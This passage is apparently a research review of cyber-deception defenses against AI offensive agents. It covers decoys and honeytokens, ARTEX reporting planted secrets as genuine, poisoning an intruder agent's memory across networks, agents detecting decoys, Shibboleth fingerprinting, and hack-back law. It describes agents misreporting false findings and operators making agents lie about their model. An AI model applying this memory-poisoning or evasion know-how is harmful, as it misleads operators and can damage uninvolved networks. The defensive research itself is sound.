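With the planned decoys, ARTEX still exploited the copies of 14 of the 40 original applications and 12 of the 20 new ones. The main danger is that attacks can reach the real target before the router confirms the attacker, which took a median of five or six requests, or 20 to 27 seconds. This happened in 2 of the 31 valid runs on the original applications, but the attempts did not compromise the target.

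The router also never had to tell clients apart, because each attacker had its own entry point. On a public website, an attacker who switched to a new address would start again as an unknown client.

Roh and colleagues did not compare the shadow copy with blocking confirmed attackers. In a small experiment, Ghifiardi's *Optional Traps* (2026) found that decoys prevented no more theft than an ordinary fix. A 4-billion-parameter model stole protected records in all 20 sessions when the application leaked a real key. It stole none in 20 sessions after Ghifiardi closed the leak, and none in 20 when a fake key replaced the real one. The fake key did let the defense identify and cut off the attacker in 19 of those last 20 sessions.

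A defender who only wants to protect an application may therefore gain little more than a warning from a shadow copy. A copy has an advantage over blocking when the defender wants to influence what an agent remembers, because the agent keeps working and recording findings in a place the defender controls.

### False findings in the agent's report

Roh and colleagues also checked whether ARTEX passed the planted information on to its operator. Across the 120 tasks with decoys, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine on 30. In 20 of those it had no working exploit, so the false result came from a decoy alone. In another 7 runs it recorded a planted secret but questioned it, and in 18 the secret appeared only in the raw output of its tools.

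ARTEX questioned findings when it could test them. One fake endpoint returned the same secret even when asked about a closed port, and ARTEX concluded that the endpoint could not be trusted. In another run, ARTEX tried a leaked administrator password and called it a decoy when the login failed. It then reported a planted key from the same file as genuine, perhaps because the key had no obvious use and was harder to test than a password. In five runs, ARTEX's report called one item a decoy but presented another planted secret as real.

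Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs with decoys. This may be partly due to how it was tested. Both attackers were told to be skeptical of convenient shortcuts, but only the instructions for Opus gave leaked credentials and backup files as examples and asked for a list of any decoys. The researchers also collected the two attackers' answers in different ways.

An operator who trusts such a report may waste time on a useless secret or wrongly believe that an attack succeeded. If the agent saves its findings, the false one can also carry into a later session.

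### What passed between ARTEX's runs

Roh and colleagues ran all their ARTEX attacks on a single installation, which carried records from one run to the next. ARTEX's agents share a graph during each task, and ARTEX also keeps a database of the systems it has examined across tasks. When an agent asks for the known systems, it receives what earlier runs recorded for the same host: endpoints, services and sometimes credentials or files, each with a short note on how an agent found it.

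The experiments reused network addresses and reshuffled the applications among them for each condition. As a result, agents in 147 of 176 recorded runs received records about a different application that had previously been at the same address. In 22 runs, some of the records came from an earlier attack on the same application.

These records could have helped ARTEX by pointing to a real weakness, or misled it with decoy addresses and fake credentials from an earlier run. ARTEX received records from other tasks in 31 of the 59 runs without a defense but in 116 of the 117 runs with decoys, perhaps because the database had filled up by then.

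To see whether this explained the results, Roh and colleagues repeated their comparisons, excluding every application for which either condition had received records from an earlier attack on it. The main result held. Among the original applications, there had been 15 that ARTEX compromised only without a defense and none that it compromised only with the planned decoys in place. The exclusions reduced the 15 to 13. Among the new applications, the counts went from 15 and 0 to 11 and 0. If the defense had no effect, each of these 11 applications would be equally likely to be in either group, and the chance of all 11 being in the same group would be 2 × 0.5¹¹, or about 0.001.

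The exclusions did shrink one minor difference. Before them, the extended version moved exploits to the copy on six applications where the planned decoys alone did not, and the reverse was true on three. After them, the counts were three and two. The difference was not statistically significant before or after the exclusions.

The check cannot rule out an effect from records about other applications, because almost every run with decoys had received some of those records. Testing for this effect would require a fresh installation for each run.

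This is the most direct evidence so far that an offensive agent's memory can carry findings from one target into an attack on another. ARTEX wrote the records and later recalled them without anyone trying to plant them. Roh and colleagues did not measure how often an old record changed an agent's plans.

The recall step also depended on reused addresses. Two companies' public websites have different addresses, so an agent attacking one would not normally recall records about the other. Internal networks may be an exception because many use the same private address ranges. An agent might recall a record about one victim's server when it attacks an unrelated machine with the same address at another victim.

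### Models that name a trap and attack it anyway

In *Honeyquest for LLMs*, Prinos, Brush and Denton (2026) found that many models show the same mixture of suspicion and belief as ARTEX's reports. They showed 21 models the same 174 snapshots of computer systems, such as file listings and server logs, according to hrbrmstr's *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (2026). Each model marked the lines it would attack and the lines it thought were traps. The models chose to attack about 78% of the traps, compared with about 37% for people. When a model's reasoning had identified something as suspicious, the model still chose to attack it in about 73% of cases.

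The method comes from *Honeyquest* (2024), an earlier study of people. It counts a participant as fooled if they mark any planted line for attack. The results show that recognizing a trap does not reliably make a model avoid it. They don't predict how often an agent would be fooled during an attack, because marking a line had no penalty and the models had no memory or tools for checking their guesses.

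An agent can investigate a decoy without believing what it finds there. Claude Opus 4.8 recognized traps in 98% of its reasoning and still chose to attack 73% of them, according to *Hacking the Hackers*, a white paper from the security company Horizon3.ai. Yet the same model submitted no planted secrets in Roh and colleagues' live attacks.

Decoys made people less likely to notice real vulnerabilities, but not the models, which often went after both. A planted fact works best where the agent has to look, since a decoy placed beside a real weakness may go unnoticed. In an exploratory test by Ghifiardi, a 9.7-billion-parameter model found a real leaked key and took the protected records in six requests, without touching any of the decoys nearby. In the main experiment, where a fake key replaced the leaked one, the smaller model nearly always used it.

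Legitimate agents look in such places too. In another of Ghifiardi's tests, an agent that had been given the correct key found the fake one, used it instead and lost its access.

### Agents that look for decoys

Most of these attackers had no specific guidance on what a decoy looks like. In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) built two versions of a penetration-testing agent that differed only in the prompt. One received raw evidence from its scans, and the other also received an explanation of the fingerprints of known decoys, such as incomplete or unchanging replies.

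Across three models and 11 network setups, the version without the explanation identified 19% of the decoys, while the version with it identified 97%. Both mistook the real service for a decoy 0.7% of the time. The telltale signs appeared about equally often for both versions, so the uninformed one had the evidence but did not interpret it as deception. An agent with experience memory could presumably store such an explanation once and use it against every later target.

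An attacker who recognizes a decoy can also put the defender's records at risk. Cordeiro and colleagues showed that an attacker could freeze one kind of decoy without triggering its monitoring, and could change the information another kind showed to later visitors.

The 97% applies to widely used open-source decoys with known fingerprints. Wang and colleagues tested AgentSnare against Rouxii running on GPT-5.4, and Rouxii exploited none of the 15 real applications, down from three without a defense. Rouxii based 77.6% of its claims of success on decoy evidence, compared with 96.5% for PentestGPT on the same model. Knowing the signs of common decoys thus gave Rouxii only limited protection against an unfamiliar one.

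An agent does not have to be certain about a decoy to avoid it. Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, designed an agent that ranks possible targets while working within a fixed budget. It first rejects hosts that strongly resemble known decoys, then scores the rest:

r = b × V − (1 − b) × P

Here b is how genuine the host looks, from 0 to 1, V is the severity of its vulnerability on the same scale, and P is the penalty for entering a decoy, which the researchers set at 0.438. In a hypothetical example, one host looks very genuine (b = 0.9) and has a moderate vulnerability (V = 0.6), so its score is 0.54 − 0.04 = 0.50. Another has a severe vulnerability (V = 0.98) but looks doubtful (b = 0.55), so its score is 0.54 − 0.20 = 0.34. The agent attacks the more genuine-looking host first. It also lowers a host's score as it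 spends more of its budget on it.

After breaking in, the agent runs harmless commands to see whether the machine behaves like a real one, and then tries to send data out. If the machine fails these tests, the agent leaves. On a test network of 8 decoys and 12 real machines, Xie and colleagues found that this approach helped the agent use its budget effectively. But they had set up the decoys to block outgoing connections and the real machines to allow them. Many well-protected real servers also block outgoing connections, so the agent might mistake them for decoys and leave.

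A defender can exploit this caution by making real systems look fake. In October 2026, Tracebit planted a false security report that described the real targets in a cloud account as decoys. GPT-5.6 Cyber and models from the Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek families reached at least one objective in 39 of 40 runs without the report and in 2 of 40 with it. Some agents accepted the warning and stopped early, leaving targets they could have exploited.

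Stronger models were harder to mislead. When Tracebit combined the false report with eight other techniques, OpenAI's Astra still reached an objective in 8 of 10 runs, while Claude Opus did so in 3 of 10 and GLM in 2 of 10. None of these tests measured how an agent behaved on another network afterward. If an agent saved the warning as a general rule about what decoys look like, it could avoid similar real systems at its next target.

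## Seeding an offensive agent's memory from a defended network: a worked scenario

No published experiment appears to have followed a planted memory entry from a decoy on one network into an attack on another. Researchers have tested parts of this sequence separately, mostly with AI office assistants. A hypothetical case shows how the parts fit together and where evidence is missing.

Suppose an operator uses one offensive agent against a series of organizations. On network A, the agent breaks into a decoy, reads what the defender planted there and saves notes. A week later the operator sends it against network B, which belongs to someone else and shares no machines with A. A's defender cannot reach the operator's computers, so the agent itself has to store the planted content. When Wang and colleagues designed AgentSnare, they similarly assumed that the attacker controls the agent's memory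 and that the defender knows neither the agent's model nor its tools.

### From the decoy to the next target

The agent has to read the planted content before saving it to memory. When Roh and colleagues tested ARTEX against decoys, a planted secret appeared in its findings, report or tool output in 55 of 110 valid runs, including 30 in which ARTEX reported the secret as genuine. Each run covered a single web application, and an agent on a larger network would have more ways to miss the decoys.

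The write step has the best support of the three memory steps. ARTEX saved addresses, services and sometimes credentials from each run, and the espionage group GTG-10007 had its agents save what they found at their victims. However, these records describe particular systems, so most of those about A would be useless at B.

Lessons are more likely to apply to both networks. *ASPIRE* (2026) describes an agent that tests other AI agents for weaknesses to prompt injection and carries lessons from one target to the next. It stores the decisions that advanced or stalled its search, such as when to abandon an exhausted approach, and the context in which each lesson applies. It does not store specific attacks for reuse, because they often fail on other targets. An intruder's agent built this way would keep its conclusions from network A but few of the details. This scenario assumes that intruders'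 agents write such lessons, since investigators have found little evidence of what those agents store.

Recall depends on the type of memory. A notes file will be in the prompt at B, but retrieval memory returns the entry only if something at B resembles it. ARTEX, which looked up its records by host address, would normally find nothing about A while working at B. After Yang and colleagues filled five memory systems with about 50 harmless conversations, the systems recalled planted text in 5% to 44% of later tasks. The agent would be most likely to recall the entry if it concerned something the two networks share, such as the same server software.

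The best evidence on the act step comes from *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which tested planted rules in OpenClaw and Claude Code, running on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agent read a planted rule in one session. The researchers then removed the source and gave the agent an ordinary task in a new session. They made the write step easy by asking the agent to adopt a workflow convention, so the results are more informative about the later steps. Once the agent had stored a rule from outside content, it followed that rule in 59 to 76% of later tasks, depending on the harness and model.

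Those later tasks were of the kind the rule addressed. In a separate test, the planted rule called for an unrelated summary instead of the ranking the user had requested. The agents produced the summary in only 5.0% of runs in one harness and 2.5% in the other. Success meant something different in this test, so the gap does not exactly measure the effect of relevance, but it suggests that a stored rule can change how an agent does its task much more easily than it can replace the task.

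Wang and colleagues also tested two conditions that would matter at network B, a delay and a mismatch between the rule's stated scope and the system in the later task. After four unrelated sessions, the share of Claude Code agents that followed a rule they had stored fell from 70% to 60% on GPT-5 and from 62.5% to 50% on Gemini. The mismatch made agents 20 percentage points less likely to store the rule, but those that stored it still followed it in 63 to 67% of cases. Labeling a note as being about A may therefore not stop an agent from applying it at B.

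All these agents did office or maintenance work, whereas an offensive agent gets constant feedback from its target. The AgentTrap study by Wang and colleagues describes how penetration-testing agents form hypotheses about vulnerabilities and revise them after each response. B's real replies could therefore correct a false belief from A, if the agent tests that belief.

### Three kinds of content and four aims

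The defender could plant an instruction, a false fact or a misleading lesson. It might want to keep the agent away from A, waste its effort later, get it to use a honeytoken that reveals its presence, or turn it toward another target. The ratings below are judgments based on the experiments, not measured rates.

| Planted content | Avoid network A | Waste later effort | Reuse a honeytoken | Attack another target |
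|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | Least plausible |
| False fact | Most plausible | Doubtful | Plausible | Doubtful |
| Misleading lesson | Plausible | Plausible | Doubtful | Doubtful |

A false fact that makes A look worthless or full of decoys is most likely to work. The agent needs to recall that fact only when it returns to A, where the addresses and host names match the stored record. Tracebit's false security report had this effect on most models within a single engagement.

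A honeytoken also suits these agents because they save credentials they expect to use, so the defender does not have to persuade them of anything else. But A's defender gets an alert only if the agent tries the token at A or at an outside service that reports such attempts. If the agent tries it on B's login page, B sees one more failed login and A's defender learns nothing. Even an alert reveals just a connection and a time, which may lead only to another compromised machine.

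A misleading lesson is a more promising way to waste the agent's effort at B than a false fact, because the lesson doesn't have to mention A. The closest model is Noor and Jiang's attack on SED, in which SED itself wrote an overbroad policy after a real incident. *Memory Transfer Learning* finds that coding agents make similar mistakes when they carry over misleading starting points, false signs that a step worked, or procedures that don't fit the new task. In penetration testing, Peng and colleagues found that background material that didn't match the target sent agents after the wrong vulnerabilities.

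A general suspicion of decoys might also slow an intruder down. Cordeiro and colleagues cite the Tularosa study of 130 professional red-teamers, who attack networks to test their defenses. Those who knew that deception might be present made less progress and put in more effort, even when they could not reliably identify the decoys. But teaching an AI agent about decoys could backfire. An explanation of how common decoys behave made Rouxii much better at spotting them, so an agent that learned accurate signs of decoys at A might also avoid B's.

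Using an instruction to turn the agent toward another target is the least plausible pairing. The operator has already chosen B, so the planted text would have to replace the task, which rarely worked in the MemHarmBench test. Newer models also tend to recognize explicit instructions in a target's replies. A false fact might work better on an agent that picks its own targets, because GTG-10007's agents used earlier findings to extend their target list, but people were still heavily involved in that group's choices. The new target could also be an innocent organization.

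A misleading lesson gives the defender even less control over the agent's later targets. The lesson might make the agent prefer one kind of software, but the defender could not predict whose servers the agent would then attack.

These aims also benefit different defenders. A's defender gains directly if the agent stays away or reveals itself. If the agent wastes effort at B, that mostly helps B, which planted nothing and may never know why the attack went badly.

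### The chain in numbers

If the agent reads the planted content with probability 0.5 and then stores it with probability 0.5, the chance that the entry is in memory after A is 0.25. This is close to the 27% of valid runs in which ARTEX recorded a planted secret as genuine, although a recorded finding may not reach a later target.

Next, suppose retrieval memory returns the entry at B with probability 0.3, within the range that Yang and colleagues measured in well-filled memories. The agent then follows it with probability 0.2. That is somewhat above the 12 to 13% they found for three of those systems and far below the MemHarmBench rates for closely matched tasks. The chance that the entry changes the engagement at B is:

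0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.015, or 1.5%

If the entry stays in memory and the later engagements are independent, the chance that it changes at least one of the next ten is 0.25 × (1 − 0.94¹⁰), or about 12%. The table compares this agent with three others. In the case with reviewed memory, a person removes four out of five planted entries before the next engagement.

| Memory after network A | Entry kept | Recalled at B | Followed when recalled | B changed | At least one of ten changed |
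|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared retrieval memory | 25% | 30% | 20% | 1.5% | 12% |
| Shared notes file, always loaded | 25% | 100% | 20% | 5% | 22% |
| Shared retrieval memory, reviewed | 5% | 30% | 20% | 0.3% | 2% |
| Erased after each engagement | 0% | 0% | not applicable | 0% | 0% |

The numbers are illustrative, but the differences between the rows follow from how each memory works. Loading every note makes B more than three times as likely to be affected as retrieving a few does. The gap is smaller over ten engagements because neither figure can exceed the 25% chance that the agent stored the entry. The ten-engagement figures are probably too high, because the effects in MemoryDojo seemed to cluster in some runs.

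Erasing the memory prevents the entry from affecting the agent's work at B, however persuasive the content was, but it does not protect the agent while it is still at A. If the engagement at A lasts several sessions, the agent loads its notes each time, and those notes concern the network it is attacking. With a follow rate of 0.6 for such closely matched work, the chance that the entry changes a given later session at A is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.15. With these numbers, a defender is ten times as likely to mislead an intruder during the same engagement as at the next target.

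Erasure also has to cover every copy. A false finding could survive in the agent's report, a shared database or the operator's own memory, and the operator could then repeat it in the instructions for B.

### The missing experiment

The records that ARTEX carried from one application to another remain the closest evidence of carryover, but nobody has established whether those records changed ARTEX's behavior.

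A direct test would send agents with persistent memory against two networks that have different addresses. The first network would contain planted content for only half of the agents. The researchers would measure each memory step separately.

If the true rate were 1.5%, they would need about 200 such runs with planted content for a 95% chance of seeing at least one changed engagement. Starting with the entry already in memory would raise the rate to 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% and reduce the number of runs to about 50, but it would leave the write step untested.

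Cost need not be an obstacle. In Roh and colleagues' experiments, a typical ARTEX run used 9 to 14 million input tokens, most of them reused from a cache. Running 200 trials against each of two networks would take roughly 4 to 6 billion input tokens. Peng and colleagues spent just over $2,500 on more than 10 billion tokens in their study of penetration-testing agents.

### Why the defender works blind

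A's defender sees only the requests that reach the network and the commands the agent runs on A's machines. Unlike an experimenter, the defender cannot open the agent's memory to check whether the entry is there. Pasquini and colleagues call this position "blind and passive", because the defender can neither see the agent's messages and internal tool calls nor query its model.

This makes it hard to improve the planted content. When Yang and colleagues tuned their text, the model doing the tuning had a description of the memory system and feedback after each trial on whether the text had failed at storage, recall or action. A defender has neither. If the agent never comes back to A, it may have stored the false fact and believed it, but it may equally have forgotten A, finished its work there, or received a new target from its operator.

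If an agent does come back, the defender may not recognize it. *Make the Adversary Spend More* (2026), which proposes decoys that remember earlier visitors, treats recognition as a probability estimate. The evidence can include network addresses, login methods, timing and the order of commands. An operator can change many of these between visits.

Knowing the agent's software helps only a little, because many intruders use the same tools. Suppose 5% of new intrusions come from the agent that met the decoy. Its combination of model and harness shows up in 90% of its own return visits and in 30% of other intrusions. When the defender sees that combination, the probability that this is the same agent is:

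(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3) = 0.14

So the match raises the probability from 5% to 14%. The defender would still most likely be looking at someone else's agent.

### What Shibboleth can identify

Shibboleth, which Pasquini and colleagues described in November 2026, identifies an agent's model and harness from how the agent interacts with a decoy. The decoy offers something useful to the agent, such as deployment keys, but requires certain interactions first. Shibboleth does not need a successful prompt injection.

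To identify the model, the decoy may include a connection procedure that requires the model's name. It may also require a written record, such as the reason for a server change. A classifier then compares the wording with samples from known models. Using both kinds of evidence, Shibboleth identified the right model among 15 candidates in 90 to 92% of runs on two decoys. The accuracy held on a harness or type of task left out of the training data.

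The agents' own statements were enough to identify the model in 84 to 90% of runs, depending on the decoy, while writing style alone was enough in about half. Agents also gave false names in 32% of runs, often those of older models that were no longer available, so the researchers took the first valid name that was not on a list of common false ones.

An operator can exploit this dependence by telling the agent to lie about which model it is. In a test with six models, the agents gave the assigned false name in 92% of runs, and the combined method's accuracy fell from 95% to 8%. Writing style alone still identified 77% of the lying agents. The researchers raised the combined method's accuracy to 79% by ignoring any declared model for which they had no writing samples. An operator could presumably get around that by choosing a well-known model's name.

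Identifying the harness required different clues. Some harnesses mask passwords in a tool's output before the model reads it, and each has its own rules for stopping slow commands and running several tools at once. The researchers built a decoy whose ordinary steps exposed these differences, and used it to identify the correct harness in 92% of runs among four candidates: Hermes Agent, OpenClaw, OpenCode and Claude Code. Claude Opus 5 ran only in Claude Code, so the test could not fully separate the effects of model and harness for that pair.

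These accuracies come from laboratory runs with short lists of candidates. A small deployment on the internet has since recorded real attack attempts. In one, Shibboleth identified DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness, neither of which was in the test set. ARTEX, the framework a defender in late 2026 might most expect to face, was not among the four harnesses.

### What this says about memory

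A defender can partly infer an agent's default memory from its harness. If Shibboleth identifies the harness as Hermes or OpenClaw, which both load saved notes into new sessions, persistent memory is probably available.

It does not show whether the operator has turned memory off, added a separate memory system or created a new profile for each victim. These settings determine which row of the table applies, so two agents with the same model and harness could be in different rows. It also cannot show whether the agent saved anything from A.

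Identifying the agent would be more useful for rehearsal, because a defender who knew the likely model and harness could run a copy in a laboratory and see what it saves from a decoy. The result would still depend on guessing the memory system correctly. Even when Yang and colleagues tuned a separate planted text for each memory system, GPT-5.4-mini changed its behavior in 49% of later tasks with Memora but only 0.3% with Graphiti. Graphiti recalled the text in 38% of tasks, so the text usually had no effect even when the model received it.

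Knowing the exact harness may matter less for the write step. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) describes planted texts that were developed on a simple imitation of OpenClaw and also worked on the Hermes and NanoClaw harnesses, and on agents that used Mem0 instead of files. But those texts targeted personal assistants, which have more reason than an intruder's agent to save a stranger's message.

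The masking that reveals a harness could also spoil a honeytoken. If the harness shortens a fake credential before the model reads it, the agent may save a version that can never work. A defender might then detect no use of the token and wrongly conclude that the agent had not stored it.

### The operator's trade-off between learning and isolation

Keeping separate memory for each engagement is the operator's surest protection, and it preserves much of memory's usefulness. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026), memory within a single engagement raised PentestGPT v2's score on a set of web-hacking challenges from 77 to 85. On a practice network, it let the agent keep the credentials it needed to break into a fourth machine. An agent that started each engagement with an empty memory would keep both advantages.

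It would lose the ability to learn from one victim to the next, and no study measures that loss directly for intrusions. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) offers a rough guide. In it, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 retried security tasks they had failed, using feedback from the failed run. This raised success on the full task by 5 to 7 percentage points. Without feedback, the agents mostly repeated their mistakes. Because the retries were on the same task, the benefit at a different target would presumably be smaller.

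Evidence from other kinds of shared knowledge is mixed. *Memory Transfer Learning* reports that coding agents generally benefit from memories of other kinds of work, and that larger and more varied collections help more. But when Peng and colleagues removed the knowledge bases from six penetration-testing frameworks, three improved significantly, one from 42 to 57 and another from 83 to 90. Those knowledge bases contained reference material rather than the agents' own notes, and they helped when they held tested exploits for specific known flaws. An operator might therefore lose little by discarding general advice, but more by discarding working procedures.

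Suppose, for illustration, that shared memory produces 5 extra successful intrusions in every 100 later engagements, while an entry planted at A changes 1.5 of those engagements. Sharing is worthwhile for the operator unless each changed engagement does more harm than losing 5 / 1.5, or about 3.3, successful intrusions. A few wasted hours would do less harm than that, but a honeytoken that exposed the operator's servers might do more, so a cautious state group could choose isolation where a criminal group would not.

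Some defenses fall between sharing all memory and erasing it. *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (2026) lists memory audits and gradual decay of old entries alongside isolation, but warns that strong isolation or decay can remove useful context. Reviewing notes also slows down agents that are attractive for their speed, and the reviewer needs some way to tell false findings from true ones. A false note that an exploit failed is harder to spot than an instruction from a stranger because it looks like ordinary work.

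An agent can do some of this checking itself. *ASPIRE* retrieves an old lesson as a suggestion, then keeps, weakens or suppresses it according to evidence from the new target. This should correct a false belief about a technique the agent tries, but it protects less against a lesson to avoid a technique. The operator could have the agent retest a few rejected techniques at each target, but this would take more time and create more traffic for defenders to notice.

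Using a stronger model is another defense, but it helps unevenly. Claude Opus 4.8 submitted none of the planted secrets in Roh and colleagues' tests, while GPT-5.5 readily saved false facts in Pulipaka and colleagues' experiments. Operators also cannot always use the best model. Pasquini and colleagues had to exclude the most capable proprietary models from most of their tests because those models refused offensive tasks, and they could include Claude Opus 5 only through a special access program for security work.

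## Who is harmed and who is responsible when a redirected agent acts

A defender who tries to change an intruding agent's behavior may give it false information on the defender's own system, cause it to run code on the intruder's machine, or cause it to act against a third party. In the United States, the first is generally lawful and the second is very likely a crime. The third can make the defender responsible for harm to people who had no part in the original intrusion. Planted entries are hard to classify because the defender writes them on its own system and the agent then carries them elsewhere.

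### The three acts in US and British law

The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), prohibits accessing a computer without authorization and sending a program, information, code or command that intentionally damages a computer. Raghavan, Engelking and Tang (2026), in *Cyber Offense*, give the rule of thumb that organizations may generally act within their own networks but take a legal risk when they act outside them.

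A company can therefore run a decoy and record what an intruder sends it. It can also put digital tripwires in its files, but a beacon that keeps reporting after the intruder has taken the file could violate the CFAA. In Bloomberg Government's *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull Legal Limits*, the lawyer John Carlin places such beacons in a "grayer area" that comes closer to hack-back if the defender uses them to cause damage. A fake password carries less risk because no code runs on the intruder's machine.

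A false fact that the agent saves to memory contains no code, and the intruder's own software copies it. But the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers sending information as well as programs, and it defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data. A prosecutor could argue that a defender who wrote the text to corrupt the operator's records intended such damage. The defender could reply that the intruder took the text from a system it had no right to enter. No US court appears to have decided such a case.

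The law is clearer about a defender who gets the agent to open a connection or run a script on the agent's own machine, as Mantis does in its counterattack. The operator has not authorized the defender to access the machine, and deceiving the agent does not give the defender permission. Raghavan and colleagues think a company would almost certainly violate the CFAA by disabling an attacker's systems by technical means without government authorization.

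Another federal statute, which could apply to attacks on third parties, treats a person who willfully causes a crime as if they had committed it directly. A defender who plants text recommending network B as a target could fall under that statute. A defender who plants a false fact about a common product, without considering B, probably lacks the necessary intent, though B's owner might still sue for negligence.

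British law uses wording that fits a redirected agent more closely. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offense by causing a computer to perform any function in order to gain access that they know is unauthorized. The more serious offense of impairing a computer covers people who cause the act as well as those who do it, and recklessness about the damage can be enough. A defender who knew that a planted entry might disrupt someone else's network could therefore risk prosecution even if they weren't targeting that network. In December 2025 the UK's security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering a legal defense for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities, though such a defense would not by itself permit hack-back.

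### Private hack-back in 2025 and 2026

On August 12, 2026, President Trump ordered a program in which vetted US companies can hack foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) requires officials to approve every operation in writing. They may not approve an operation likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount to a use of force under international law.

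The White House program for private-sector cyber operations relies on an exception in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for lawfully authorized work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies. According to Cooper and Chertoff (2026), in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, no court has squarely decided whether that exception covers private companies working for those agencies. Companies outside the program gain no new right to hack back.

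The memorandum's definition of a cyber operation includes manipulating information on a target's system, which would probably cover planting an entry in the memory of an operator's agent. But the program approves operations against identified criminal groups, and a decoy affects anyone who breaks in. The rules for mistakes also fit planted entries poorly. A company that finds it has unintentionally targeted an American's system must stop the operation and notify the government, but it cannot stop an entry that is already in the memory of someone else's agent.

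The company might also have to pay for the harm. WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Signals Greater Private Role in Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) warns that state and common law could make contractors liable to innocent third parties. Cooper and Chertoff add that, after a recent Supreme Court decision, contractors cannot claim immunity for conduct the government did not specifically order or authorize. They apply this to companies' own AI agents, which would be outside government supervision if they exceeded their limits. An entry that took effect at network B weeks after the approved operation would raise a similar problem. Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack* advises companies to audit the decoys and tripwires they already use.

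DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that by mid-October the administration was moving to appoint the program's leaders but had not decided how to pay or protect participating companies. Bailey (2026), in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, expects executives at companies large enough to make a difference to avoid operations with such poorly defined risks.

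Some members of Congress want to go further. Rudolph describes a House bill from August 2025 that would let the president license private companies to pursue cybercriminals abroad. Senator Mike Lee's office announces a similar Senate bill in *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks*. Both bills would revive letters of marque, which once authorized private citizens to seize enemy ships. According to Stener's *Delegating Hacking Back*, Congress has twice declined to pass an earlier proposal to let victims hack back, citing concerns about attribution, foreign policy and immunity.

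### When a state is involved

International law on countermeasures applies between states, so it matters here when the defender acts for one government and the agent belongs to another. Companies in the US program act only on the federal government's behalf, so other countries would probably treat their operations as acts of the United States. The intruder may also be working for a state. Under the memorandum, a foreign group counts as not state-run unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. The memorandum's definition can include criminal groups with state support, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime*.

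Suppose an agency of state X sends an AI agent into a network in state Y, and Y's government plants an entry in the agent's memory. If Y has only left false documents on its own system, it has probably broken no obligation to X and needs no legal justification. If the entry disrupts systems in X, Y may have to justify it as a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that an injured state takes to make another state stop breaking the law.

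The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study by an international group of legal experts, sets out the conditions for Y's response. X must have breached an obligation it owed to Y. This is uncertain if the agent was only spying, because the experts concluded that peacetime cyber espionage does not in itself violate international law, although the method used may. Y's response must also be proportionate to the injury Y suffered and aim to make X comply with the law.

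A planted entry is an awkward countermeasure because the state that planted it should end the measure once the offending state complies, but cannot remove the entry. Secrecy is also a problem, since a state normally has to call on the offender to stop and notify it of the planned response before acting. In its 2021 statement on international law in cyberspace, the UK took the position that prior notice is not always required. That position helps a state whose planted entry works only if the operator doesn't know about it.

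Countermeasures also do not excuse breaches of obligations to other states. If the agent then disrupts a hospital in state Z, Y cannot justify the harm by citing X's conduct, because Z did nothing wrong.

If the operator is a criminal group, Y has no state to take countermeasures against unless it can hold X responsible. One possible basis is due diligence, a state's duty not to knowingly let its territory be used for cyber operations that seriously harm other states. The *Tallinn Manual* treats this duty as binding and requires a state to take feasible steps to end such an operation. X could be at fault if it knowingly tolerated the group. Y could also have a duty to act if it learned that a company on its territory was planting entries that caused serious harm in Z. Y could make the company shut down its decoy and warn Z, but it could not take back the entries already planted.

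Governments disagree about whether this duty is binding in cyberspace. Germany accepted it in its 2021 position paper, while the UK said in its statement that there is too little state practice to establish a specific binding rule.

### Three ways harm can spread

**The agent runs on an innocent person's machine.** Raghavan and colleagues point out that attackers often work through hijacked company servers, university networks and personal devices. A defender who enters such a machine breaks into another victim's computer, and that victim can sue under the CFAA. In a shared data center, the damage may also reach other customers on the same hardware. The Mantis paper by Pasquini and colleagues suggests that a defender could use the captured machine to gather intelligence or enter the attacker's network, but the defender may not learn whose machine it is until after entering it.

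Wasting the agent's resources can also harm the wrong person. If the operator is using a stolen AI access key, as members of ShinyHunters did, the key's owner pays for the extra usage caused by Mantis's tarpit. Pasquini and colleagues also suggest using up bandwidth by having an agent scan fictitious machines. A mistake in the addresses would send that traffic to real machines.

Pasquini and colleagues treat exploiting a decoy as evidence of malicious intent, but the agent may belong to a penetration tester who has permission to do so. If a decoy leads that agent to record that a known flaw in a common product cannot be exploited, and the agent shares memory across clients, it may skip the flaw at the next client and give that client a clean report. The client would then remain exposed without knowing it, even though nobody had attacked it.

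The defender can reduce this risk by telling testers about the decoys, or by planting nothing when traffic comes from the testers' addresses. These steps would make the test less realistic and would not help a tester who reached the network by mistake.

**The changed behavior affects an uninvolved network.** In the scenario with networks A and B, wasting the agent's later effort can harm B as well as the agent's operator, because it can mean a longer intrusion into B, with more scans and more failed logins. An agent that repeats a useless procedure on a fragile hospital system might do damage that a quick theft would not.

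This harm can add up even when the success rate is low. The scenario assumed a 1.5% chance that content planted at A would change a given later engagement. If 200 such agents attack A and each then attacks ten other networks, the expected number of changed engagements is 200 × 10 × 0.015 = 30. A's defender would not know which networks those engagements targeted.

### What victim B can see

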